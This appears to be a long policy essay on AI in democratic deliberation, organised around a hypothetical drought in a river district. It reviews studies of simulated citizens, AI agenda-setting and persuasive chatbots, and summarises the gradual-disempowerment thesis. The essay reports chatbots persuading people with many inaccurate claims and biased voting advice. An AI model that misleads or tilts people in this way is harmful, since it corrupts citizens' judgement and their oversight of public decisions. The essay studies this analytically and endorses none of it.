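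Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of the discussion, including its disagreements. That is a sensible aim, but a council should then treat the endorsement like approval of the minutes and still vote on the plan.

Defenders can also point out that few people deliberate without such tools, and that for most people the alternative to AI mediation is a comment form that perhaps nobody reads. In a country with 50 million adults, a new 150-member assembly every week would take about 6,400 years to include everyone once.

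This is a good argument for using AI to collect and sort opinions, but a weaker one for the claim that AI can make mass deliberation possible, because people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI speeds up mediation without reducing that effort. If 10,000 people each spend 15 minutes on one question, they spend 2,500 hours in total, no matter how fast the AI works. *Habermolt* proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which means that people would not need to deliberate themselves.

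Involving more people may not be the right goal either. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed ten projects that OpenAI funded to involve the public in decisions about AI. They question the projects' shared assumptions and suggest looking for other forms of participation, perhaps outside the technology industry.

A summary of a large number of comments can also make people appear to agree when they don't. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 raise its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold these 200 into a general category such as "community impact" or drop them. Weinberg wants systems to show people how each comment was classified and let them report mistakes. Weinberg would also bar a tool from public use if it failed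 independent tests of whether it preserves dissent.

A council could test the summary without relying on the supplier. If staff read 200 of the 10,000 comments, chosen at random, they would have about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one about the neighbourhood, and would find four on average. They could then check whether the summary mentions that concern. This would take a day or two.

### Democracy in the loop

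Such checks leave the design of the system to experts. Ohren and colleagues propose "democracy-in-the-loop", which would give participants a say in the design. It builds on two older ideas. With a human in the loop, one operator supervises a system, usually to prevent errors, and has little power to question its purpose. "Society-in-the-loop" is meant to build the public's values into the system, but tends to rely on the assumption that members of the public agree on them. Under democracy-in-the-loop, a group of citizens would deliberate about the system while using it, challenge its assumptions and have it changed.

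The main tool is "meaningful friction", a deliberate obstacle that makes people stop and think. About 70 people tried it in late 2024, in workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin on how the European Union should manage the effects of AI on jobs. Participants could question a chatbot based on GPT-4, but each group had to agree on the wording of every question first. The system also showed its 30 sources and sorted participants into eight political types, such as "technology skeptic" and "worker advocate", which affected how it framed its answers.

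Agreeing on a question made people discuss what they wanted to know. Many participants disliked the political types and said these would deepen divisions. Participants in Kraków rejected government sources, while those in Madrid were wary of the news media. Groups criticised the chatbot's flat, official-sounding answers, as the designers had hoped.

The workshops show that friction can get people to argue about a machine, but they are weak evidence that it improves deliberation. They had no comparison group without the obstacles, and the findings come from field notes and interviews with the facilitators. Participants had no formal decision to make and could not freely redesign the system, so the workshops did not complete the feedback loop from objection to redesign. In the river district, completing it would mean that residents who objected to the eight types could have them removed before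 the next meeting.

Friction also slows a group down. A group that needs 20 minutes to agree on a question can ask only six in two hours. The delay may be worthwhile for a decision about the wetland's future, but not for a survey about the water office's opening hours.

### What happened after a consultation on Uber

One of the clearest effects on policy comes from Polis, an online platform much simpler than a language model. In 2015 vTaiwan, a public consultation project in Taiwan, used it to discuss how to regulate Uber. Participants posted short statements and voted on one another's, but could not reply, which made it hard to start a quarrel. Software grouped people by how they voted and showed which statements had support in every group. De Liddo and colleagues describe this grouping as machine-learning clustering, whereas Ohren and colleagues do not count Polis as AI.

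People began on opposing sides but came to agree on matters such as insurance and licences for drivers. The rules the government adopted in 2016 reflected several of these points and allowed app-based taxi services with licensed drivers. The consultation was not binding, and officials also negotiated with Uber and the taxi industry, so nobody can say how different the rules would have been without the consultation.

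Newer projects handle much longer contributions. Weinberg reports that California's Engaged California program first used AI to sort comments on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, and that the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses to a land-use dispute. The number of responses analysed does not show whether a council took them into account.

Weinberg proposes that organisers, working with independent auditors, use AI to trace what happened to each recommendation. A small council would need only a public list showing each recommendation, the council's decision and its reason for any refusal. If the list showed after three years that the council had adopted only the proposals it already favoured, residents would have good reason to stop taking part.

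## How democratic deliberation can be displaced

Deliberation has been displaced when hearings, votes and elections continue but citizens' reasoning no longer shapes the result. For example, a council can consult residents for years and still adopt only the plans it already favoured. If residents talk a question over and change their minds, and the decision would once have changed with them but now would not, their deliberation has been displaced. This can happen gradually. Public hearings that used to alter one plan in three and now alter one in thirty have lost most of their influence, even if just as many people attend.

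Displacement differs from other ways in which citizens can lose or give up influence:

| | Do democratic procedures continue? | What happens to citizens' reasoning? | Example in the river district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delegation | Yes | It sets the task and can end the arrangement | The council lets its hydrologist set weekly flows, and can take the job back |
| Manipulation | Yes | It shapes the result, but someone has corrupted it | A company forges well readings before a vote |
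| Open seizure of power | No, or only as a show | It has no effect, and everyone knows it | A governor dissolves the council |
| Displacement | Yes | It has little or no effect, and people may not notice | Residents debate a plan that the council takes from a computer model whatever they say |

Delegation can displace democratic deliberation even when nobody plots or lies. This can happen if a council keeps its right to take back a task it has given to an AI system but stops asking residents whether it should.

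### Simulated citizens

A government that wants to know what the public thinks can ask a language model to answer as members of the public would. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) defines digital representation as an AI acting in a person's place so that the decision comes out as it would have with that person. If an AI could do this perfectly, the person would not need to attend.

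Models can look close to meeting this standard. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave two models profiles of Americans who had voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, listing each voter's race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. For 2020, both models predicted about 85 per cent of individual votes correctly, and their totals for the Democratic candidate were off by 3.1 and 1.4 percentage points.

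The errors were much larger for some groups. Both models overstated the Democratic share among Native American voters by nearly 14 points, although the sample included only 89 of them. The errors for gender were more consistent. In all three elections, the estimates from one of the models, Claude, were too Republican for men, by 8.5 to 10.6 points, and too Democratic for women. The estimated gap between men and women was about three times its real size, but the errors partly cancelled out, so the total looked accurate.

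These errors were hard to remove. Asking Claude five times and taking the majority answer did not help, because it gave the same answer all five times for more than 99 per cent of voters. Telling Claude not to under-represent the views of a voter's racial community raised its error for Native Americans in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points. Leaving gender out of the profiles reduced the largest gender error by 42 per cent, but leaving out race increased the errors for racial groups. Whoever writes the profiles therefore partly decides which groups the model misrepresents.

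Predicting a vote between two parties is also fairly easy for a model given the voter's ideology. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested a wider range of questions. They built "digital twins" of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies. The average correlation between the people's answers and their twins' was 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. On a separate measure of accuracy, the twins scored 74.8 per cent, compared with 74.6 per cent for a model given only 14 demographic facts about each person and 62.9 per cent for random answers.

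More data might improve the twins, but people leave very different amounts of it. A retired politician with three published books would be much easier to imitate than a farmhand who rarely writes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) raises this problem of unequal data and concludes that language models are not ready for full use in such systems.

If an AI agent stands in for a citizen in deliberation, its answers also have to change as the citizen's would. In 2017 a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume building the nuclear reactors Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among members who took a side, 57.0 per cent favoured resuming before they received any information, 59.3 per cent after studying the arguments and 59.2 per cent after a three-day meeting. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, built 498 AI agents from real survey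 records and repeated the process with six models. The agents' initial support for resuming ranged from 29 to 89 per cent depending on the model, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction.

The government followed the real panel's advice and resumed building, whereas all six simulations produced the opposite recommendation. Discussion among the agents also had little effect on the result, since agents that saw only their own earlier statements reached similar positions. The test put the models at a disadvantage, because each agent had only a few facts about its respondent and the simulated session was much less extensive than the real one. Jang and colleagues suggest using such simulations to find arguments, which people can then judge.

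The best case for digital representatives is that they could represent people who would otherwise have no say. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2026) used votes by residents of Aarau, Switzerland, on which local projects to fund. The researchers removed voters who resembled likely abstainers, such as people who distrusted institutions, and put AI stand-ins in their place. When stand-ins replaced more than half of the missing voters, the result moved significantly closer to what it had been when everybody voted, especially under counting rules designed to give different groups a fair share of the projects.

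This is a reasonable argument for adding stand-ins to a low-turnout vote, but not for replacing the vote. The "abstainers" in Aarau had voted, which let the researchers check the result, but people who really stay at home may want different projects. A city that can simulate a vote cheaply may also stop paying for real ones. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* warns that simulated consultation could gradually replace real engagement when budgets are tight.

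Letting people correct the AI agents that deliberate for them would help, but it does little for those who don't know that their agent has given an opinion. On *Habermolt*, a platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, people can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and a weekly e-mail shows them something it did that may misrepresent them. But of 906 opinions that the platform's developers compared, only 33 came from an interview between user and agent on the topic. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike, and in one deliberation 36 of 54 began with the same phrase.

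### Control of the agenda

Citizens can cast every vote themselves and still have little influence if someone else chooses what they vote on, and in what order. Suppose the river district has equal numbers of farmers, city residents and conservationists, who rank three plans as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | Protect farms | Protect city | Protect wetland |
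| City residents | Protect city | Protect wetland | Protect farms |
| Conservationists | Protect wetland | Protect farms | Protect city |

Two thirds of the district's voters prefer the farm plan to the city plan, two thirds prefer the city plan to the wetland plan, and two thirds prefer the wetland plan to the farm plan. If the district votes on two plans and then votes between the winner and the third, the third plan always wins. A system that schedules the votes can therefore get any of the three adopted, even though everyone votes honestly and every count is correct.

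A human chair has the same power, but one AI system could set the agenda for hundreds of councils and also answer residents' questions about the options. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) shows how an apparently neutral adviser can tilt a choice. It compared a language model's advice to German voters with a formula that matched voters to parties using experts' ratings of where the parties stood. The two agreed for just under 70 per cent of voters, but the model recommended the right-wing AfD much more often than the formula did and hardly ever recommended two parties on the left, Die Linke and the BSW.

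The best argument for such advice comes from the same study. Voters with little formal education or interest in politics benefited most from the model's help in finding parties that shared their views. Newspapers and party manifestos often fail to reach these voters, so a biased adviser may still leave them better informed than no adviser would. Voters can also correct for bias by consulting several sources that lean in different directions, but this works less well if most people ask the same model.

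Residents can guard against a biased agenda if they can add a plan, change the order of voting or ask for every pair of plans to be compared. In the example above, comparing every pair would show that no plan beats both of the others. The residents would then know they had to negotiate, a need that the sequence of votes had hidden.

### Chatbots that persuade

An AI system that persuades people could displace democratic deliberation if the outcome depends on who can produce the most arguments, whether or not those arguments are true. Persuasion alone does not necessarily displace deliberation, because changing people's minds is part of it.

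*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 people in the United Kingdom who each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average persuasive set-up moved them by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

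Giving chatbots personal information about the people they were talking to added less than one point to their persuasive effect, although many people fear that chatbots will tailor messages to each person's weaknesses. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked better. So did having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, which raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 to 9 points. That made it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model, so the richest companies are not the only ones that can build chatbots this persuasive.

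In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30 per cent of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

Chatbots can change voters' opinions, though opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about some ballot measures. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reviews experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 American election. The chatbots raised support for their candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. A realistic estimate is that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point,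 though vote choice is a different measure from support. The effect reached double digits on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, where most people probably had weaker loyalties. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning candidates. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the 2,306 participants in the presidential experiment knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

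*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to prepare. In written conversations, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, it still moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did.

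The AI lost its entire advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and length. Before the limits, it sent almost 300 words at a time and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. With them, it made about 12. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied. The number of claims seems to have mattered more than whether they were true.

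The best reason to doubt that chatbots will decide elections is that the effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Participants had also signed up for paid studies, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, longer than most voters would give a campaign. If a campaign got 5 per cent of an electorate to have such a conversation, average opinion would move by about 0.6 points at first (0.05 × 12.9) and 0.1 points after several months.

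This reassurance applies only to single conversations. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so an assistant that leaned slightly one way could have a larger total effect than any campaign. Giving both sides of a debate equal access to the models would not be enough to prevent this. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models could still favor one side by deciding which positions their systems will argue for.

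### Losing practice and bargaining power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their societies without any sudden takeover by AI. Governments and companies respond to people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI systems take over more of these roles, institutions will need people's cooperation less and have less reason to listen to them. These losses of influence can reinforce one another. For example, a company that makes its money with few employees can spend some of it lobbying for rules that weaken those employees' remaining protections. The paper concludes that this process could end in an existential catastrophe, even if no AI system openly attacked anyone.

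Suppose 30 keepers open and close the river district's sluices by hand. If the council adopts a plan that most residents consider outrageous, the keepers can refuse to carry it out. Once software runs the sluices, the council no longer needs the keepers' cooperation. Residents can still vote, but they have lost a way to make the council listen between elections.

People can have political influence without doing paid work. Most pensioners do none, yet politicians in many countries court them because they vote. However, pensioners have allies among workers who expect to retire one day, and a whole population without work would not. Norway's government receives large oil revenues, which it could collect without much help from most citizens, but the country was a stable democracy before it found the oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a fall in people's economic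 importance if they are already in place when it happens.

*Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly an argument about incentives and doesn't measure how much influence people have already lost. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also depend on people responding too slowly or too weakly, which is harder to predict. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for regulation, international coordination and research to strengthen human influence, so its warning is conditional on how people respond.

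Institutions can lose skills as well as bargaining power. If the river district's council holds no real hearings for ten years, its staff may no longer know how to run one, and the farmers' association may have dissolved because it had nothing to do. The finding that doctors detected fewer growths after their clinics introduced AI suggests that professional skills can fade within months, but there seems to be no comparable evidence about civic skills.

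Automation can also bring people into politics. In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson describes the dispute over an algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated at first, but patients and donor families joined them and argued about what would be fair. They had a specific algorithm to argue about, and their arguments changed it. It took about ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept.

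### Lafont's objection to shortcuts

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that reformers defeat the purpose of democracy if they accept less public debate in return for better decisions. In her view, citizens govern themselves only if they can come to see the laws they live under as at least reasonable. Such a shortcut means that citizens must accept whatever a better-informed group decides, without first being convinced. Lafont calls this blind deference when citizens have no control over that group and no good reason to think it would decide as they would after reflection.

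Her argument applies even to citizens' assemblies whose members initially resemble the population. After several weekends of study, the members know more than everyone else and may have changed their views, so they no longer resemble the people outside. A farmer who disagrees with the assembly cannot tell whether the same study would have changed the farmer's own mind. A simulated assembly makes this worse because it has no human members, so the farmer cannot even ask a neighbour who took part what convinced them.

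Lafont accepts delegation when citizens can check and challenge their representatives, because they are then not deferring blindly. She also accepts assemblies that start a public debate instead of replacing it. An Irish citizens' assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on most abortions, but the ban ended only after a national campaign and a 2018 referendum, in which voters could hear the assembly's reasons and still reject its recommendation.

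Andrew Sorota, a researcher on democracy and AI, thinks people are already used to giving up this kind of control. Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes a "paradigm of deference" in which citizens vote every few years and leave the rest to officials and experts. AI fits easily into this arrangement because it makes deferring even more convenient. Sorota expects that people who let machines decide everyday matters will find it hard to take back control when the stakes are higher. In Sorota's view, better explanations would not solve the problem, because "a decision explained is still a decision imposed".

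The forecast about habits is plausible but uncertain. Sorota cites a Pew study in which people opened far fewer links when Google showed an AI summary above its search results. That shows that people accept a convenient answer, but they could do so without becoming less able to judge a political question. Someone who no longer has to read a 90-page budget might have more time to argue about what the money is for.

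### The people democracies already leave out

Defenders of AI assistance can reply that Lafont and Sorota compare it with a democracy that hardly exists. Voters already defer to central banks, courts and drug regulators. Children and most foreign residents cannot vote in national elections, and many people who can vote don't. Those who take part don't expect to have much influence either. In a 2023 survey reported by the OECD, just over one in three people thought their government would change a policy if most of the public opposed it, and fewer than one in three thought it would adopt the view expressed in a public consultation.

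This reply is a good reason to count the people a process has always ignored. If twelve landowners used to dominate the river district's hearings, a simulation that included farm labourers and tenants could bring their interests into the discussion for the first time. By the definition above, it would not displace the labourers' deliberation, because their deliberation had never shaped the result.

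People's existing deference to those in power is a weak reason to leave them out of decisions. Workers and women won the vote by organising, striking and persisting, often with demands that those in power had not expected. A digital representative built from a survey can't do any of this. If labourers were surveyed in March, it can reproduce their answers, but it can't call a meeting in June because the wells have run dry. Deference is also easier to end when the person in charge holds an office that others can compete for.

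### A simulated assembly that chooses the right plan

Suppose the river district's council replaces its residents' assembly with 100 AI stand-ins. They debate the drought overnight and vote to give the farms 44 million cubic metres, the city 22 million and the wetland 14 million. The council adopts this plan in the morning. Suppose also that residents would have approved the same plan in a referendum in the autumn.

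The simulation seems to have worked by the standard Jarrett and colleagues propose, but approving a plan is different from choosing it. Residents might have approved several plans if the alternative was no plan, and the order of the votes can decide which of three plans wins. The referendum would show that most residents could accept the plan, not that they would have arrived at it themselves.

In a harder version of the case, which removes this doubt, a real assembly would have chosen exactly the same numbers after two evenings of argument. Nobody then receives less water because of the simulation, but the residents' deliberation has still been displaced, because the plan did not depend on what they thought. If new well readings had changed their minds in June, stand-ins built from a survey in March would still have voted the same way.

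Objecting to a correct result would be pedantic for the canal-cleaning timetable, but when a quarter of the farms' water is at stake, the residents lose something of practical value. The farmers never hear whether anyone in the city considered their losses, so they have less reason to accept the cut. If the river falls further next year, no resident will remember why the farms got 44 million and not 46, or which concession made the difference. The council also took a serious risk, because it could not have known that the plan matched the residents' wishes without asking them, and simulations of the Korean panel had produced the wrong majority all six times.

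There is also a moral loss, though people will disagree about its size. The residents got what they wanted but did not decide it, like Slater's employer, whose assistant ordered the right furniture without asking. If the question were whether the valley should give up farming altogether, many would mind not deciding it themselves more than they would mind a slightly worse plan.

A council could keep most of the simulation's benefits by treating the overnight plan as a draft. It could publish the plan with the strongest objections the stand-ins had raised, then let 100 residents amend it over two three-hour evening sessions. That would take 600 hours of their time, and they might end up with the same 44, 22 and 14. But the farmers would have heard the city's reasons and would know whom to argue with the following year.

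## Designing systems whose goals stay open to question

If the river district's council treats a machine's overnight plan as a draft, residents can change the numbers in it. But they may still be unable to change the goal used to set them, in which case the same dispute will return with next year's draft.

Suppose the council has told its system to divide the farms' 44 million cubic metres "according to need", and the supplier has defined need as a farm's average water use over the past five years. Two neighbours own orchards of the same size. With careful irrigation, each needs 600,000 cubic metres a year to keep the trees alive. One floods the orchard and uses 900,000, while the other has paid for drip irrigation, which brings water straight to the roots, and uses 600,000. In the drought every farm gets 73 per cent of its past use. The first neighbour gets 660,000 and can save the orchard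 by wasting less, but the second gets 440,000 and loses trees.

The system has measured everything correctly and followed its instructions, but its goal is wrong. Correcting the goal requires reflexivity, the capacity of a system or institution to question and revise its own goals and methods.

### Two things that resemble reflexivity

A system can correct its errors without evaluating its goal. The district's system might compare its forecasts with the river gauge every week and become very accurate, but it would still give the thrifty grower too little water because its rule equates need with past use. In *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, Lewis and Sarkadi (2023) compare such learning to a game of ping-pong, in which both players improve while the ball and the rules stay the same. They also cite a recruiting tool at Amazon that learned from past hiring decisions and discriminated against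 women. The tool could not check whether those decisions were a good guide, just as the district's system could not check whether past use reflects need.

*Reflexive governance* (2018), which the policy researcher Peter Feindt co-wrote, distinguishes "reflective" government, which considers a problem thoroughly, from "reflexive" government, which also takes in the values of different groups and may change its own procedures as a result. By this standard, a language model that reviews its own output is reflective at most. It may usefully notice that the farms' shares add up to 45 million instead of 44 million. It may even criticise the definition of need, but the criticism changes nothing unless someone has the authority to act on it.

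### Where the idea comes from

The sociologist Ulrich Beck made the term "reflexive" well known in the early 1990s. He argued that the success of modern institutions produces side effects, such as nuclear disasters and climate change, that those institutions cannot handle by their own standards. By "reflexive" he meant that society had to confront its own effects. Environmental policy researchers adopted the word after decades of regulation and market incentives had achieved less than they had hoped, and used it for institutions that deliberately examine their own assumptions.

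*Deliberation as a Catalyst for Reflexive Environmental Governance* (Dryzek and Pickering, 2016) adds that institutions must pay attention to signals from ecosystems, which cannot file complaints. *Deliberating in the Anthropocene* (Pickering, 2015) notes that John Dryzek's account includes the capacity to reconsider core values such as justice. Dryzek and Pickering think most powerful institutions lack this capacity, partly because their past choices generate feedback that seems to confirm those choices. In the river district, growers would keep pumping to protect their record of past use, and the council could mistake heavy pumping for evidence of need.

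Dryzek and Pickering cite citizens' forums on genetically modified food as evidence that ordinary people can be reflexive. These forums almost always recommended more caution than policymakers did, who were more committed to economic growth. The forums show that citizens with access to experts will question what officials take for granted. But forums that reach the same conclusion nearly everywhere might be relying on an unexamined assumption of their own.

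### Architectures for reflective AI

Lewis and Sarkadi begin with a standard design for a learning system. One part acts, a "critic" scores the results against a fixed standard, and a third part adjusts the system's behaviour to raise the score. They add a layer that models the system itself, other people and the prevailing norms. It resembles the inner voice that Socrates described, which never told him what to do but sometimes held him back. The additions come in four tiers:

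| Tier | What the system can do | Example in the river district |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulate the effects of an action and block it | Stop an order that would kill an orchard |
| 2 | Learn new models from experience | Learn that farms with drip irrigation have no water left to save |
| 3 | Offer several ways forward, including safe ways to stop | Present three rules for sharing water instead of one |
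| 4 | Express what it has learned in new terms | Measure need by the survival of trees instead of past use |

The system can test whether a different score would serve its higher-level goals better, but it does not set those goals. It could therefore replace past use as the measure of need, while people would still decide whether to share water by need. This division is sensible, but a new measure can move millions of cubic metres of water from one group of farmers to another, so a change that seems technical may be a political decision for the people it affects.

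The design is still a sketch, but most of its parts exist separately, and researchers have built simple versions of the first tier into robots. Lewis and Sarkadi list the harder steps as open problems, including how to put people's values into a formal model without erasing their different interpretations of those values.

Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, want people and machines to reflect together. They adapt a four-step control loop (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) from self-managing computer systems. Engineers originally wanted this loop to free people from managing the system, but Jonker and colleagues bring people back into every step. They also add wide reflective equilibrium, a philosophical method developed from the work of John Rawls.

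The method compares moral principles, judgments about particular cases and background theories, and adjusts whichever fits badly until all three agree. For example, most residents would judge that the thrifty grower got an unfair share. That judgment counts against the principle that need means past use, unless someone finds a good reason to give up the judgment. In the proposed system, either the person or the machine can raise an objection like this, and each must be able to explain its view to the other. The system logs every decision with its reasons, and the person has the final say.

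Their worked example is an assistant for negotiators. A user who thinks fairness means meeting needs wants to give a poorer opponent the better deal. When the opponent rejects an offer in their own favour, the assistant alerts the user. The user asks why and learns that the opponent's pride is hurt, because the opponent thinks a fair deal is an equal one. They add a side job that the opponent can do for the user, and the new deal satisfies both ideas of fairness.

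The underlying program, Pocket Negotiator, exists and can log bids and estimate preferences, but the reflective version was hypothetical when Jonker and colleagues described it. None of Pocket Negotiator's bidding strategies contained a definition of fairness that the program could explain to a user. The example also gives one person the final say, whereas thousands of people in the river district disagree about what is fair.

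### AI reflectors and the case against binding use

Revel and Pénigaud's *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025), also titled *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, proposes an AI reflector to help a large group examine its own views. A language model would first talk to each person privately about an open question, supplying facts and opposing arguments. It would then summarize where people agree and where their differences cannot be reconciled. The Habermas Machine predicts how each participant would rate each draft, but the reflector would not necessarily do so.

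An AI reflector is suitable for reopening goals because it poses an open question. Revel and Pénigaud observe that citizens' assemblies have struggled to redefine the issues organisers give them. A council that asks how to divide 44 million cubic metres will get numbers, but it may hear about the drip irrigation if it asks what is wrong with the way the district shares water. Revel and Pénigaud think assemblies are much better than an AI reflector at forming a group that takes responsibility for its proposals, since the reflector's participants never meet.

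They oppose letting such summaries bind anyone, for three reasons. First, nobody can follow how a model turns thousands of conversations into a paragraph, whereas voters can see how officials count votes. Second, nobody can verify that the model treated every contribution equally, and it cannot be held accountable for the result, because it can produce plausible reasons for any result. Third, people might defer blindly to a judgment they believed superior to their own.

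These reasons rest on the view that a group has no single will to measure. A government that claimed to have found one could tell its opponents that they were mistaken about what they wanted. Revel and Pénigaud accept that elections are imperfect measures too, so this view alone doesn't favour voting over AI summaries. The point about counting is stronger, because a losing candidate can ask for a recount, but there is no comparable check on a summary. The model could list the comments behind each sentence, but the links it gives might be false.

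Revel and Pénigaud proposed AI reflectors but did not build one, and they did not know whether a model could give equal attention to thousands of contributions. The generative social choice experiment had to split even 100 participants into groups of 20 or fewer.

### Who may set and revise the goals

Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, argues that one human supervisor is enough when everyone shares the goal, but not when people's interests conflict. A pilot can supervise an autopilot without consulting the passengers because everyone on board wants to land safely. But software for driverless cars might protect passengers in ways that put pedestrians at greater risk, and the engineer supervising it has no special right to decide how to divide that risk.

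Rahwan therefore proposes "society-in-the-loop", which combines human oversight with a social contract. The affected groups would agree on how to trade one value against another and on who benefits and who loses out. They would then monitor whether the system kept to the agreement. Ohren and colleagues objected that this approach tends to assume people already agree on values, but Rahwan's version starts from competing interests. Its weakness is that it does not specify how the groups would reach agreement. By 2017 Rahwan and colleagues had collected more than 30 million answers to moral dilemmas about driverless cars. These answers show what respondents prefer, but they do not give anyone the authority to make the most popular answer a rule.

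The agreement would also need regular revision, because technology changes people's values. Rahwan gives the example of smartphones, which have changed what people expect to keep private.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, provide a scale for how much power a company or other authority has handed to a democratic process. If the river district's supplier controls the definition of need at the start, the levels are:

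| Level | Role of the democratic process | Who defines "need" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The supplier |
| 1 | It gives advice | The supplier, after hearing from residents |
| 2 | Its decision takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a set procedure | A residents' panel, subject to the supplier's veto |
| 3 | Its decision is binding | The panel |
| 4 | A binding process starts automatically under set conditions | The panel, which must meet if, say, orchards die |
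| 5 | It also controls the rules for such processes | The panel, under rules that residents control |

Few companies have gone far up this scale. In 2023 Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI model. The company decided how to use the results and trained a deployed model on one of the principles, so Ovadya and colleagues place the exercise at level 1. They place Meta's Oversight Board at level 4 for its rulings on individual posts but only at level 1 for its advice on policy, because the board can order Meta to restore a post but can't make the company change the rule that led to the removal. Meta did not design the board to represent the public, so a high level doesn't make a process democratic in every respect.

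Ovadya and colleagues think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision burdens others, they cannot easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense. Water shares meet all three conditions. But the river district also has an elected council, and a panel that could bind it would move power from one democratic body to another. It might be better to leave the final vote with the council and adopt only the automatic start from level 4.

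A vote on the definition of need may also come too late. If the system learned only from the records of large farms, it may misjudge small ones under any definition. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) therefore call for collective control at every stage of development. The affected groups would help decide whether to use AI at all, which data to train it on, how to label the data, what kind of model to build, what it should aim for, when it is good enough to deploy and how it behaves in use.

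Each stage corresponds to a problem in the theory of voting. Suppose five groups have to agree on how large the system's forecast error can be before the district must stop using it, and they propose 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12 per cent. The average is 7 and the median is 6. If the last group exaggerates and asks for 50 per cent, the average rises to 14.6, but the median stays at 6. Using the median therefore gives groups less reason to exaggerate.

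Bachmann and colleagues also describe tests for the finished system. One is whether stating its preferences ever leaves a group worse off. For example, if conservationists admit that the wetland can survive on 14 million, the system might never offer more. An auditor could run 200 decisions with and without their statement and count how often the statement made the outcome worse for them. Another test is whether the same group loses year after year.

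Bachmann and colleagues did not test any of the mechanisms they propose or settle who counts as an affected group, and they left monitoring after deployment out of scope. The last omission matters in the river district, where the fault in the definition of need appeared only once the system was in use.

### A design for the river district

The district could begin by publishing the system's objective on one page: "The city gets 22 million cubic metres and the wetland 14 million. Farms share the remaining 44 million in proportion to need. Need means average use over the past five years." The district would note beside each sentence who adopted it and when. Residents would see that the council voted for the first two sentences and the supplier's engineers wrote the third.

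Every plan should state its uncertainty and who bears the risk. For example, a plan might read, "The river will probably supply 80 million. There is a one-in-ten chance of less than 76 million, and farms would bear that loss." Farmers could then object to carrying all the risk, even if they accepted the forecast.

People who disagree with a plan could attach a page of objections, preferably including a prediction. "Orchards that already save water will lose trees" is more useful than "this is unfair" because the council can check in September whether it came true.

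The district also needs contestability, which means that people affected by a decision can in practice challenge it and get it changed. Its complaint form should separate claims that the system made an error from objections to the rule itself. An inspector can settle a claim of error, such as a wrong meter reading, within a week, with the courts as a last resort. An objection to the rule should count towards reopening the goal. Otherwise the thrifty grower will be told every year that no error was found.

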